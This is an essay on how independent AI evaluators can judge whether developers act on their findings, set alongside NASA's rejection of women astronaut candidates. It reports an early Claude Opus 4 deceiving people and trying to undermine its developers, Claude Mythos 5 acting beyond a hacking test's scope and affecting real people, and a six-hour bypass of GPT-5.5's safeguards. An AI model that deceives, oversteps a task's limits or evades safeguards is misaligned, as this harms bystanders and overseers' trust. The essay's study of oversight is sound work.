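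Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, with a budget that Brundage and colleagues put at £66 million a year, so it does not need developers' fees. But ministers can change its priorities, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may not welcome a damaging report about one of them. The institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers do, but still a limited amount. It also helps to fund METR, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between testers with no financial ties.

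Commercial firms have other incentives. *The case for AGI safety products* lists Irregular, which sells evaluations and security products, and the AI Underwriting Company, which writes safety standards and provides insurance. Brundage and colleagues see promise in having insurers pay for audits, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. This works for ordinary losses but less well for a catastrophe, since an insurer's liability normally stops at the policy limit.

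Developers could also pay into a common fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes. An evaluator would then no longer depend on the company it was testing. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund. If the Forum also chose who received the money, evaluators would have to please all the developers instead of one.

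Brundage and colleagues recommend no single payment model, because there is little evidence on which works best. They want evaluators to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Accountants also use rotation, in which a client must change its auditor, or the partner in charge, every few years. Rotation would be hard to introduce soon for AI, because perhaps a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on testing the most advanced models, and many of their organisations specialise in one kind of risk.

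### Closeness and distance

Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that evaluators should work inside the developer with the same access as employees. Its head also wants them to start before a model is finished. But evaluators who spend months inside a company get to know the staff whose work they are judging, and outsiders will wonder how much that affected the report.

It can help to have one organisation test the model from inside and another, which does not need the developer's goodwill, check the full record. METR has done a small version of the second job by reading the unredacted text of a company's safety document and saying publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Splitting the work is most useful when the developer and its critics disagree about whether a finding is true.

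NASA and the women did not disagree about that, so an evaluator with fewer ties to NASA would have helped the women little. Closer ties might have saved the Pensacola tests, if Lovelace had found someone at NASA to support the request before the Navy asked about it. They would probably not have changed the rule about jet test pilots, which the doctors had not set. NASA made Lovelace its director of space medicine in 1964, but he either did not raise the question of women again or raised it without success before he died in a plane crash the following year.

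## Deliver the findings and judge the developer's response

Lovelace announced Cobb's results at a conference in Stockholm in August 1960. Nobody has to reply to a conference talk, and NASA explained its position only in July 1962, when a House subcommittee asked. It isn't quite accurate to say, as people often do, that NASA ignored the tests, and it is easy to misjudge an AI developer in the same way. A developer that releases a model may have ignored a warning, but it may also have received the warning too late, fixed the problem quietly, or had good reason to think the evaluator was wrong.

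### What counts as declining to act

Five questions help to tell these situations apart:

1. Did the finding reach someone who could act on it before the decision?
2. Did the evaluator ask for something specific?
3. Did the developer answer, and did the answer deal with the finding?
4. What changed?
5. Would it have changed anyway?

To settle the first question, an evaluator should say which decision it hopes to influence and keep proof of when it sent the finding.

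A specific request makes the developer's response much easier to judge. If an evaluator reports only that a model is "concerning", almost any later improvement will look like a response. If the evaluator instead asks the developer not to release the model until the model deceives users in fewer than 1% of runs of a named test, anyone who can run the test can check whether the developer complied.

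The developer's answer may dispute the finding, or accept it and deny that it matters, as Low did with the women's medical results.

Evaluators will find it hardest to establish whether the developer would have made a change without the finding. The best evidence is a plan the developer wrote before receiving the finding, or the behaviour of similar companies that received none. The developer's account is useful but not conclusive, since a company that wants to look responsive may credit an outsider with a change it had already planned.

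A developer declined to act if it received a finding and a specific request in time to act on them, but neither did what the evaluator asked nor took another step against the same risk. It may have had good reasons. If it never replied, it is fair to say that it ignored the finding.

By this standard, NASA declined. Cobb proposed her simulator trial while NASA was still choosing its second group of astronauts, and the agency neither took up the idea nor offered the women another way to show what they could do. But it had explained its requirements in public, so it did not simply ignore her.

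### Direct use, slow influence and use for show

An evaluator can also look for the wrong kind of effect. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, spent years studying what government officials did with social research. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven senses in which people speak of "using" research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out a shorter version of Weiss's scheme with three uses:

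- Instrumental use is direct. Someone applies a finding to a particular decision.
- Conceptual use is slow. The finding changes how people think about a problem, and perhaps what they do about it years later.
- Tactical use is for show. Officials cite research to support a decision they have already made, or point to a study in progress as a reason to wait.

Weiss thought direct use of research was less common than researchers expected. In a 1977 article, Weiss wrote that officials use research mainly "to orient themselves to problems".

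This is a useful correction for evaluators who expect a report to stop a release. It can also become an excuse, because a developer can always say that a finding is still shaping its thinking. We should credit a finding with slow influence only if we can point to someone who cited it when the change came. It is harder to prove that a developer used a finding for show, because that depends on motive. NASA's appointment of Cobb as a consultant looks like an example, because the agency swore her in and then seems to have asked her for very little, but someone there may have meant it sincerely.

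### What the facial analysis companies fixed

One of the best-documented responses to an outside AI evaluation followed tests that Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru ran in 2017 on software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++. The software guessed whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. They used photographs of members of parliament, fairly balanced by sex and skin colour. According to WGBH News (2018), all three products were about 99% accurate on light-skinned men but made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women.

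On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them. They published the names on 9 February 2018, so each company had 52 days to respond before the public could see how it compared with its rivals.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
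|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | nearly 35% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced theirs, which is clear evidence that they acted directly on its findings.

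The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, though. Nobody had run this test on their software in 2017, so they could have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The named companies improved most on darker-skinned women and hardly at all on lighter-skinned men, but that doesn't prove much either, because there were almost no errors on lighter-skinned men left to remove. The named companies' own announcements are better evidence. The audit probably caused much of the improvement, or at least made it happen sooner, but the table alone could not establish that.

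The second test was valuable because it did not rely on what the companies reported. IBM had run its own version of the audit on its new software and found an error rate of about 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software was at least 99% confident in, and the researchers counted every answer. Neither figure is false, but a customer who accepted every answer would have got an error rate closer to 17%.

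The repair was also narrow. Anyone could have rebuilt the set of photographs from the published paper, so a company might have improved on those faces more than on others. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 algorithms, many of them on the different task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. When IBM built a more varied collection of faces, it took photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

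Slower effects followed. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the audit in letters about facial recognition, which is the kind of evidence required to show slow influence. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. These decisions came 28 months after the audit, during nationwide protests over racial injustice. The protests were surely the immediate cause, but the audit had given the companies' critics specific findings to cite.

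Amazon comes closest here to a company that received an adverse outside finding and did not act on it. It said that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version, and that guessing a person's sex was a different task from recognising a particular person. Its reply to an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union was that life would be much worse if society outlawed technologies because some people might abuse them. That is an argument against a ban and doesn't address the error rates. Police could keep using the product until 2020. But Amazon disputed the finding and may have improved the software without announcing it, so this is not a clear case of a company that accepted bad news and did nothing.

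### Advice against releasing an early Claude

Apollo Research's advice to Anthropic in 2025 was more specific than the facial analysis audit and came earlier, before the model was released. Anthropic had given Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model deceived people so often when deception helped it reach a goal that Apollo advised against releasing that version, either to the public or inside the company. Anthropic included this advice in the system card it published with the finished model in May 2025.

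Anthropic did not dispute the finding. It wrote that its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, which they traced partly to the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions too readily. After training the model further, it judged that the released version behaved broadly like its other models. Apollo thought the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice.

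So Anthropic did what Apollo asked, but doing so required little extra work, because developers normally train an early version further before release and Anthropic already knew about the problem. Apollo may have made the repair more urgent or more thorough, but Anthropic would very likely have made some repair anyway.

The assurance about the finished model also came from Anthropic's tests, not Apollo's. An evaluator in this position would do better to ask for the same test to be repeated on the version the developer intends to release. Otherwise the developer can follow the advice exactly without anyone outside the company knowing how much the model has improved. Compliance with Apollo's advice about internal use is even harder to check, because outsiders seldom learn which versions the staff use.

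The company deserves some credit for printing the advice, because doing so gave every reader a strongly worded warning to hold against it if the released model misbehaved. A cynic could call this use for show, since it lets the company display its openness, but a company interested only in appearances would more likely have summarised the advice in gentler words.

### A repair that the evaluator could not check

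In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way around OpenAI's safeguards to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with hacking. The Decoder, a German technology publication, reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI acted on this finding. It had a specific weakness to fix and responded quickly enough for the institute to mention the updates in its account. OpenAI probably would not have made these updates otherwise, because if it had already known about such a general weakness, it would have had good reason to fix the weakness before inviting specialists to attack the model.

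We still don't know whether the repair worked, because an update may stop the exact method the institute used but not a small variation on it. Without a second test, the public has little more than the developer's own account, as it would have had in 2018 if Raji and Buolamwini had accepted IBM's figure of 3.5%.

OpenAI has given the institute much better access at other times. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, it supplied unreleased prototypes of those safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also let the institute switch off individual protections and read the reasoning of the models that watch for misuse, which helps an evaluator find out which layer has failed.

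A developer could reasonably object to holding a release for one more test. Its filters run on its own servers, so it can improve them at any time, and every fix could lead to another round of testing. But running the filters on its own servers also makes a later test easy to arrange. The developer could agree to an outside test of the updated safeguards within, say, two weeks of release, and to publish the result either way.

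### METR and Anthropic's threshold

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are the hardest case, because the two organisations exchanged drafts, shared much of the same evidence and changed their positions within days of each other.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by this route. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report to rely on. It asked for a larger survey with finer answer choices, and other measurements that would give earlier warning of fast progress.

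Anthropic planned revisions, and METR expected the public report to reflect them. METR published its reviews of both the original report and the planned changes, with an appendix on how the two differed. More evaluators should do this. In the pilot of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both sides revised their documents several times. If an evaluator publishes only the last version, readers can't tell whether the report was sound from the beginning or the developer corrected it under pressure.

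The later dispute was about Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. The July 2026 policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. The baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR's access to Anthropic's internal data begins. |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its second Risk Report and says that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research. |
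| 20 October | METR reviews the report's section on misalignment. |
| 29 October | METR's access to the internal data ends. |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment of the speed-up and a review of the report's section on automated research. |
| 10 November | Anthropic amends the filing to say that it has met the threshold. |

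*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the August report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its main estimate in the private version was just under two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is correct, but it would give most readers the wrong idea.

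METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the assessment METR published the same day, most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main calculation from benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

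Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. METR's work arrived before the amended filing, but that doesn't show that it caused the declaration. On 2 November, three days before METR published, the company was already telling investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Its own estimates had also been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds an estimate of at least 1.5 in a system card from about six weeks earlier and one of about 1.7 in another. A company preparing to sell shares also has its own reasons to correct a statement to investors.

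The dates do not rule out METR's influence either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, so it must have seen a draft before 5 November, and perhaps before it wrote its 2 November filing. METR's staff had been questioning Anthropic's researchers since August, so either organisation could have influenced the other long before the public saw anything.

METR's main finding was about progress that had already happened, but Anthropic said it based its declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had written on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold already looked crossed. Anthropic therefore reached the result that METR's evidence pointed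 to without accepting that the evidence established it. That could be an honest disagreement about uncertain data or a way to act on a criticism without conceding it.

Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, responded to METR on X. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended redacting the details, which he said were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic let METR give its main conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

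The October review is too recent to classify. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, though they called this a best guess. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. This shows that Anthropic tolerated the criticism, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic acted on it. Its first two Risk Reports came out six months apart, so the next may come in February 2027, which would be a fair time to check whether its argument has improved.

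METR may also have helped to change a rule, though this is a weaker claim. In its May review, METR complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of that research itself. Two months later Anthropic had a threshold defined by speed. But Anthropic's 2024 policy had already mentioned dramatic acceleration, so METR could at most have encouraged the company to define it more precisely.

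### Anthropic's reply to the British institute

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic acted beyond the limits of the British institute's hacking test in July 2026, and Anthropic responded more visibly to the accident. The institute published its report on 4 August. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made to its security and training in response to this accident and three others it had disclosed itself. On 23 October, 80 days after the institute's report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the accident. The company's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these actions had affected real people and organisations.

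This is roughly what a good reply looks like. It is dated, describes the failures and can be checked against the investigation the institute published the same day. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, the model's tendency to reason its way to a convenient conclusion, and its willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, but the institute's report showed them affecting strangers on the open internet. The accident seems to have made a known weakness urgent, although Anthropic's own accidents would probably have led to many of the same changes. The institute also stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests.

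### Releases that left little to examine

A developer can also avoid an awkward finding by publishing little about a model, or by publishing it late. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, it did not publish a model card, its name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point out that Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar promises in Seoul in 2024. A spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The card had still not appeared by 9 April and came out later that month. Google did not answer the reporters' question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

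Google's reply was a partial answer, and its internal tests may have been good. But outsiders could not compare their own results with Google's while people were already using the model, when a comparison would have helped most.

Mahajan and a co-author (2026) discovered by accident that neither OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, nor its GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, had its own system card. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" stands for state of the art) describes how they had meant to run a biology benchmark on the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro, spending $6,000 on computing. Pro scored surprisingly well, and they noticed the missing system cards when they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare.

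They then corrected themselves, because other people had noticed the same practice with o3-pro in 2025. Also, Pro seems to run the ordinary model several times on the same problem and pick the best answer, so it is probably not a separate model. A commenter suggested that OpenAI considers Pro safe if the ordinary model is safe even when an attacker wraps extra software around it. OpenAI takes a similar position in its GPT-5.5 system card, where it generally treats the model's safety results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version.

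This argument has limits. Suppose the ordinary model solves a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If Pro makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer, it succeeds about 34% of the time. A developer that tested one attempt at a time would badly underestimate Pro, while one that tested many attempts and had a good method of choosing among them might estimate it well. OpenAI evidently knows this. It tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology because the ordinary version was close to a threshold and extra computing could raise its scores.

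Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro could cause a catastrophe, partly because OpenAI's filters also covered it. They suggested that a team of one to three people keep a set of tests ready to run on any major model released without a proper system card. The team would have a finding within days, though only after the release.

### Sorting the cases

| Outcome | Cases | Main doubt |
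|---|---|---|
| Acted before release | Anthropic, on Apollo's advice about an early Claude Opus 4. OpenAI, on GPT-5.5's safeguards, if the updates came before release as they seem to have done. | Anthropic had seen similar problems itself. The British institute could not check OpenAI's final repair. |
| Acted later | IBM, Microsoft and Face++ after the 2018 audit. Anthropic after METR's May review and after the accident at the British institute. | Each might have made some of the changes anyway. |
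| Disputed | Amazon, on facial analysis. OpenAI, on the need for separate safety results for its Pro models. | Amazon may have improved its software quietly. OpenAI's tests of the ordinary models may have been enough. |
| No answer | Google, on whether government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. | Reporters asked a question. They did not deliver a finding. |
| Changed the rule | Possibly Anthropic, with its July threshold. | The idea was in its policy before METR's review. |

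Anthropic's declaration of 10 November is missing from the table because nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether METR caused it.

NASA belongs with the disputed cases, although it disputed the relevance of the women's results and did not dispute their accuracy. Among AI developers, xAI came closest to this when it replied that its honesty limit did not cover Grok Code Fast 1. OpenAI's position on Pro is similar but easier to defend, because OpenAI offers other test results in place of the missing ones. None of these AI cases clearly shows a developer accepting an adverse outside finding before release, then changing nothing and giving no reason.

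That doesn't mean such cases are rare, because published cases are not a fair sample. Suppose evaluators deliver 100 serious findings and developers act on 30. If 80% of the findings that led to action become public but only 20% of the others do, we will hear of 24 successes and 14 failures. Developers will seem to act 63% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The gap could be this large where the developer must approve a report before publication. Journalists and university researchers probably publish a larger share of the failures than of the successes, because they need no permission and have more to write about when a company behaves badly.

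Evaluators could reduce this bias without revealing anything confidential. Each could publish yearly counts of the serious findings it delivered before release, those that received a written answer, and those it was able to retest after the developer reported a fix.

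## What later opened NASA's selection to women

NASA chose its first women astronauts in January 1978, fifteen and a half years after the hearing. The dates point mostly to causes other than Lovelace's tests, since women were chosen after Congress had banned sex discrimination in federal jobs and NASA had created an astronaut's job that did not require a pilot. If the tests did help, they had the slow kind of influence that Weiss described, and evaluators whose reports seem to have no effect could take some comfort from that.

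### The letter Johnson did not send

By early 1962 women were writing to NASA to ask how to become astronauts, and the agency's replies gave different reasons for turning them away. The Space Review's *Keep dreaming, young lady, keep dreaming* quotes two of these replies. On 26 February, six days after Glenn's flight, NASA told a student in Connecticut that it had no programme for women and was not considering one. On 13 March it told Linda Halpern of Wisconsin that it had no plans to send women into space because of the training and "the physical characteristics" required.

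An official in NASA's own life sciences office, G. Dale Smith, had already given up the second of those reasons. In June 1961 he asked Low for ideas on how to answer the mail. In his memo, which The Space Review's *You've come a long way, baby!* reprints, Smith accepted that women could qualify physically and concluded that there "must be other valid reasons" for using them or not using them. He was looking for a different reason to put in the letters while Lovelace was still testing women that summer.

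Before Vice President Johnson met Cobb and Hart, his assistant Liz Carpenter drafted a letter for him to send to James Webb, NASA's administrator. In the draft, dated 15 March 1962, Carpenter asked on his behalf whether NASA had disqualified anyone for being a woman and whether any women had the test flying and engineering background it wanted. If none did, she asked when orbital flight would be safe enough for NASA to drop those requirements. Johnson did not sign the letter. He wrote "Lets stop this now!" at the bottom, with an instruction to file it. Weitekamp found it in his presidential library in the late 1990s.

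People usually read the note as Johnson's verdict on women astronauts. That may be right, but "this" could also have meant the letter or the lobbying. According to The Space Review, NASA would probably have answered the Vice President differently than it answered Halpern. On the first two questions, Webb could have repeated Low's July statement that NASA excluded nobody by sex and that no woman qualified. The third question was harder to dismiss because NASA would have had to say when it would no longer need the rule.

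Cobb got an answer of sorts in April, when Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's work on crewed spacecraft, wrote to her: "We cannot select women just because they are women." He added that NASA would consider women if a reason to do so came up.

After the hearing, Cobb appealed to President Kennedy. In August 1962, when the Soviet Union had two crewed capsules in orbit at the same time, she sent him a telegram asking to discuss the matter. Mathay and Flores Chandler, archivists at his presidential library, write that she did not get the meeting. She wrote again on 13 March 1963, in a letter that Letters of Note's *I can be patient no longer* prints in full. She said she would settle for a short flight above the atmosphere, or one to 50 miles in the X-15 rocket plane, and that neither would have to interfere with the existing programmes. She also told Kennedy that Webb had made her a consultant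 but "never used my services".

Kennedy's White House did intervene for another group NASA had left out. His aides asked the Defense Department to look for a Black astronaut candidate, and in 1962 the Air Force suggested Captain Edward Dwight, a jet pilot with a degree in aeronautical engineering. Dwight completed two phases of the Air Force's astronaut training and was among 26 pilots recommended for a third, but NASA did not select him. The aides could look for a Black candidate without changing NASA's requirements because the Air Force already had Black jet pilots. It had no women pilots, so helping Cobb would have meant changing the requirements or having the Air Force train women as pilots. Dwight's case suggests that NASA could turn down even a candidate with the right background and White House support.

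### Why the hearing changed nothing

The subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Astronautics asked NASA for a women's programme but did not require one. Anfuso, its chairman, opened the second day of the hearing by calling NASA's criteria "wisely selected". He then urged a parallel programme to prepare women for later flights without disturbing the current ones. He wanted the military test pilot schools to admit women, and he hinted that Congress would provide the money. At the end he told Low to talk to Webb and Webb's deputy and "come up with some kind of a program", so that NASA could keep both parties' support.

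That was the closest anyone came to a threat, and it had no deadline. Anfuso, who had made the request, would probably not be there to follow up on it. Moments earlier, he had said that this might be the last time he presided over a committee, because he was taking up other duties.

The members were also divided. George Miller, who chaired the full committee, thought it "a little premature" to bring women in. Joe Waggonner of Louisiana considered the criteria beyond criticism. Fulton wanted to make putting the first woman in space a national goal. Low answered "Yes, sir, absolutely" when another member asked whether this would interfere with the existing programme.

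Nobody in the room was willing to delay the moon landing. Cobb had said so the day before, when Waggonner asked whether the country should slow another programme to put a woman in space. The dispute was about whether a small programme for women would cause a delay, and the members could have examined that more closely. Fulton pointed out that NASA used to tell the committee it could not use more money, but had asked for another $1 billion within 90 days of Kennedy's announcement of the moon landing. Cobb wrote afterwards that NASA was testing only 32 men, and that the equipment at eight sites around the country must have some free time for thirteen women or fewer. Nobody asked for a timetable for the centrifuges, which would have done much to settle the question.

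Cobb had expected three days of hearings and had asked to speak again after the other witnesses. Anfuso stopped just after noon on the second day because the House was in session, so she had to answer Low and the astronauts in a written statement. She was right to be annoyed. A third day would have let her press the point about the equipment in person, but would not have given the subcommittee more control over NASA.

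The printed record ends with her statement, Cochran's statement and the medical exhibits, and contains no findings or recommendations. It is unclear whether the subcommittee issued a separate report. Weitekamp writes that no action resulted.

Low promised to reconsider the requirements for Apollo, and in 1963 NASA began to accept 1,000 hours in jets in place of test pilot experience. Cobb had asked for this equivalence, but NASA granted it to fighter pilots, who were all men.

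### Tereshkova's flight and its American origins

Tereshkova went into orbit on 16 June 1963 and stayed for almost three days, longer than the six Mercury astronauts' combined time in space. Clare Boothe Luce, a writer and former member of Congress, responded with an article in *Life* that criticised NASA and showed photographs of all thirteen women. The Space Review quotes her as blaming "the hurdle of male prejudice" for stopping them.

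The flight embarrassed the United States, but it also took away the campaign's most urgent argument. Cobb and Fulton had told the subcommittee that America should be first to send a woman into space. After a Soviet woman flew, NASA had nothing more to lose by waiting, because the United States could not be first whether it sent a woman in 1964 or in 1983.

Lovelace's tests may have had more effect in Moscow than in Washington. Oberg argues this in *Assessing and celebrating the global impact of the “First Lady Astronaut Trainees”*, published in The Space Review, using the diaries of General Nikolai Kamanin, who commanded the Soviet cosmonauts. In October 1961 Kamanin wrote that he had been pressing for a group of women since Yuri Gagarin's flight that April. "We cannot allow an American to become the first woman in space," he wrote, because it would insult Soviet women. The Soviet leadership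 approved the plan that December. The following May, Kamanin visited Glenn's home near Washington and left believing that several American women were preparing for a flight possible by the end of the year. No American women were preparing for such a flight, and two months later Glenn told Congress that he saw no requirement to train them.

Kamanin's diaries are good evidence that he feared an American woman would fly first. They are weaker evidence that Lovelace's tests contributed to that fear, because the entries Oberg quotes do not mention them. Oberg assumes that Soviet doctors heard about the tests through the Stockholm conference. That is a reasonable guess, since Cobb was the best-known American candidate by then, and Tereshkova later told her that the cosmonauts had always expected Cobb to be first. If Oberg is right, the tests helped put a woman in space by alarming a rival who thought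 NASA took them more seriously than it did.

Oberg gives the tests too much credit in saying that they set both countries on the path to flying women. After Tereshkova's flight, the Soviet Union did not fly another woman until 1982, and NASA chose five more all-male classes of astronauts.

### The law and the Shuttle

| Date | What happened | Effect on NASA's selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | The Civil Rights Act banned sex discrimination in employment. | None directly, because the act did not cover the federal government as an employer. |
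| 1965 and 1967 | NASA chose 17 scientists and taught those who could not fly jets to do so. | Flying experience was no longer essential for every astronaut, but all 17 were men. |
| Later in 1967 | Johnson, by then president, ordered federal agencies not to discriminate by sex. | None visible. The next class, in 1969, was seven men from a cancelled Air Force programme. |
| 1972 | President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, and Congress extended the Civil Rights Act to federal jobs. | NASA started to plan for women in its next class. |
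| 1973 to 1976 | The Navy, Army and Air Force began to train women as pilots, and the service academies admitted women. | None at first, because the new pilots needed years to build up experience. |
| 1976 to 1978 | NASA recruited "mission specialists" as well as pilots for the Shuttle. | Scientists, engineers and doctors could apply without being pilots. NASA chose its first six women. |
| 1990 | NASA chose Eileen Collins as a Shuttle pilot. | None. She met the existing requirements for pilots. |

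The classes of 1965 and 1967 suggest that the test pilot requirement was not the only thing keeping women out. NASA was looking for scientists and was prepared to teach them to fly. It could have done the same for a woman with a doctorate in physics. Few women had such doctorates at the time, which accounts for some of the imbalance, but sex very likely played a part too.

*Integrating Women into the Astronaut Corps* (Foster, 2011) blames the long delay on the race to the moon, tight budgets and American ideas about women's roles, and credits NASA itself with progressive hiring policies. There was some basis for that credit even in 1962, when Low told the subcommittee that the agency employed 146 women as aerospace technologists, most of them presumably engineers, and 77 as mathematicians, although it was less willing to send women into space.

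Attitudes inside NASA had begun to shift before the law changed. The agency's *Research Guide Women*, a list of documents in its archives, describes a May 1970 letter from Slayton, one of the original seven astronauts and by then in charge of choosing crews, to a student named Marsha Ivins. He told her that NASA would not hire astronauts for some years but that women would inevitably become astronauts. Ivins became a NASA engineer in 1974 and an astronaut in 1984.

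The more important document in the guide is dated 26 September 1972. In it, Dale Myers, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, told the centre in Houston that NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, wanted a plan for including women and minority candidates in the next selection. NASA had said in 1962 that women could apply if they met the requirements, but by 1972 it was looking for a way to make sure that some were selected.

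Fletcher's request came six months after Congress extended the Civil Rights Act to federal jobs. The law is a likely cause, since it covers both race and sex and Fletcher mentioned both women and minorities. But Nixon had approved the Shuttle in January of the same year, so NASA would soon have needed a new kind of astronaut anyway. The dates don't show which of the two led to the request. Probably both did, because the law gave NASA a reason to look for women and the Shuttle created jobs they could already do.

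The Shuttle helped open selection to women because it could carry a larger crew. At the 1962 hearing, Hart had suggested making "scientific observer" a separate job from pilot. Low told the subcommittee that every crew member had to be able to do every job on board. That made sense for Apollo, because two astronauts would land on the moon while the third flew the main spacecraft alone in orbit. On the Shuttle, two pilots could fly while mission specialists ran experiments, handled satellites and made spacewalks.

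Flickinger, who had helped to start the women's tests, had expected something like this. In February 1960, the month Cobb took her first tests, *Look* magazine reported his view that nobody would consider women until the country had a spacecraft that could carry three people and manoeuvre to some extent. The magazine thought that the first woman might go as "the scientist-wife of a pilot-engineer". It was right to expect a scientist, as Sally Ride, who became the first American woman in space in 1983, was a physicist.

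NASA also hired a company run by Nichelle Nichols, an actor in *Star Trek*, to encourage women and minorities to apply for the class of 1978. The half a dozen women who applied in 1962 had done so without encouragement.

All six women in that class were mission specialists. NASA had still not accepted Cobb's argument that thousands of hours in propeller planes were as good as test flying, but it had created a job that required neither. This did little to help most of the thirteen, whose main qualification was their flying. The new job required a degree in science, engineering or medicine, and even Funk, the youngest, was almost 39 when NASA announced the class.

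For Shuttle pilots, NASA still wanted long experience in jets, preferably with some test flying, which women could get only after the armed forces began training them as pilots. Collins was in her first month of Air Force training when the new astronauts of 1978, including the women, visited her base. She went on to the Air Force's test pilot school, and NASA selected her in 1990. In 1995 she became the first woman to pilot the Shuttle, and in 1999 the first to command it. She had met more or less the requirement that Low defended in 1962, and she could do so because the Air Force had opened its pilot training to women.

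### Did the tests help?

The best argument that the tests had a delayed effect is that they drew attention to the exclusion of women. Without them, Cobb and Hart would have had much less evidence to take to Washington, and there might have been no hearing. Weitekamp points out that the House was looking into sex discrimination two years before the Civil Rights Act outlawed it. Luce's article showed readers who the thirteen women were. Collins invited the surviving women to her first launch as a pilot, and most of them came.

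But we can credit the women's results with slow influence only if someone cited them when the change came. As the guide describes it, Myers' letter does not mention them. The guide's collection lacks the plan that Fletcher eventually received, but the guide refers readers to National Archives files that trace the plan's development. Those files might show that someone at NASA consulted the Albuquerque data.

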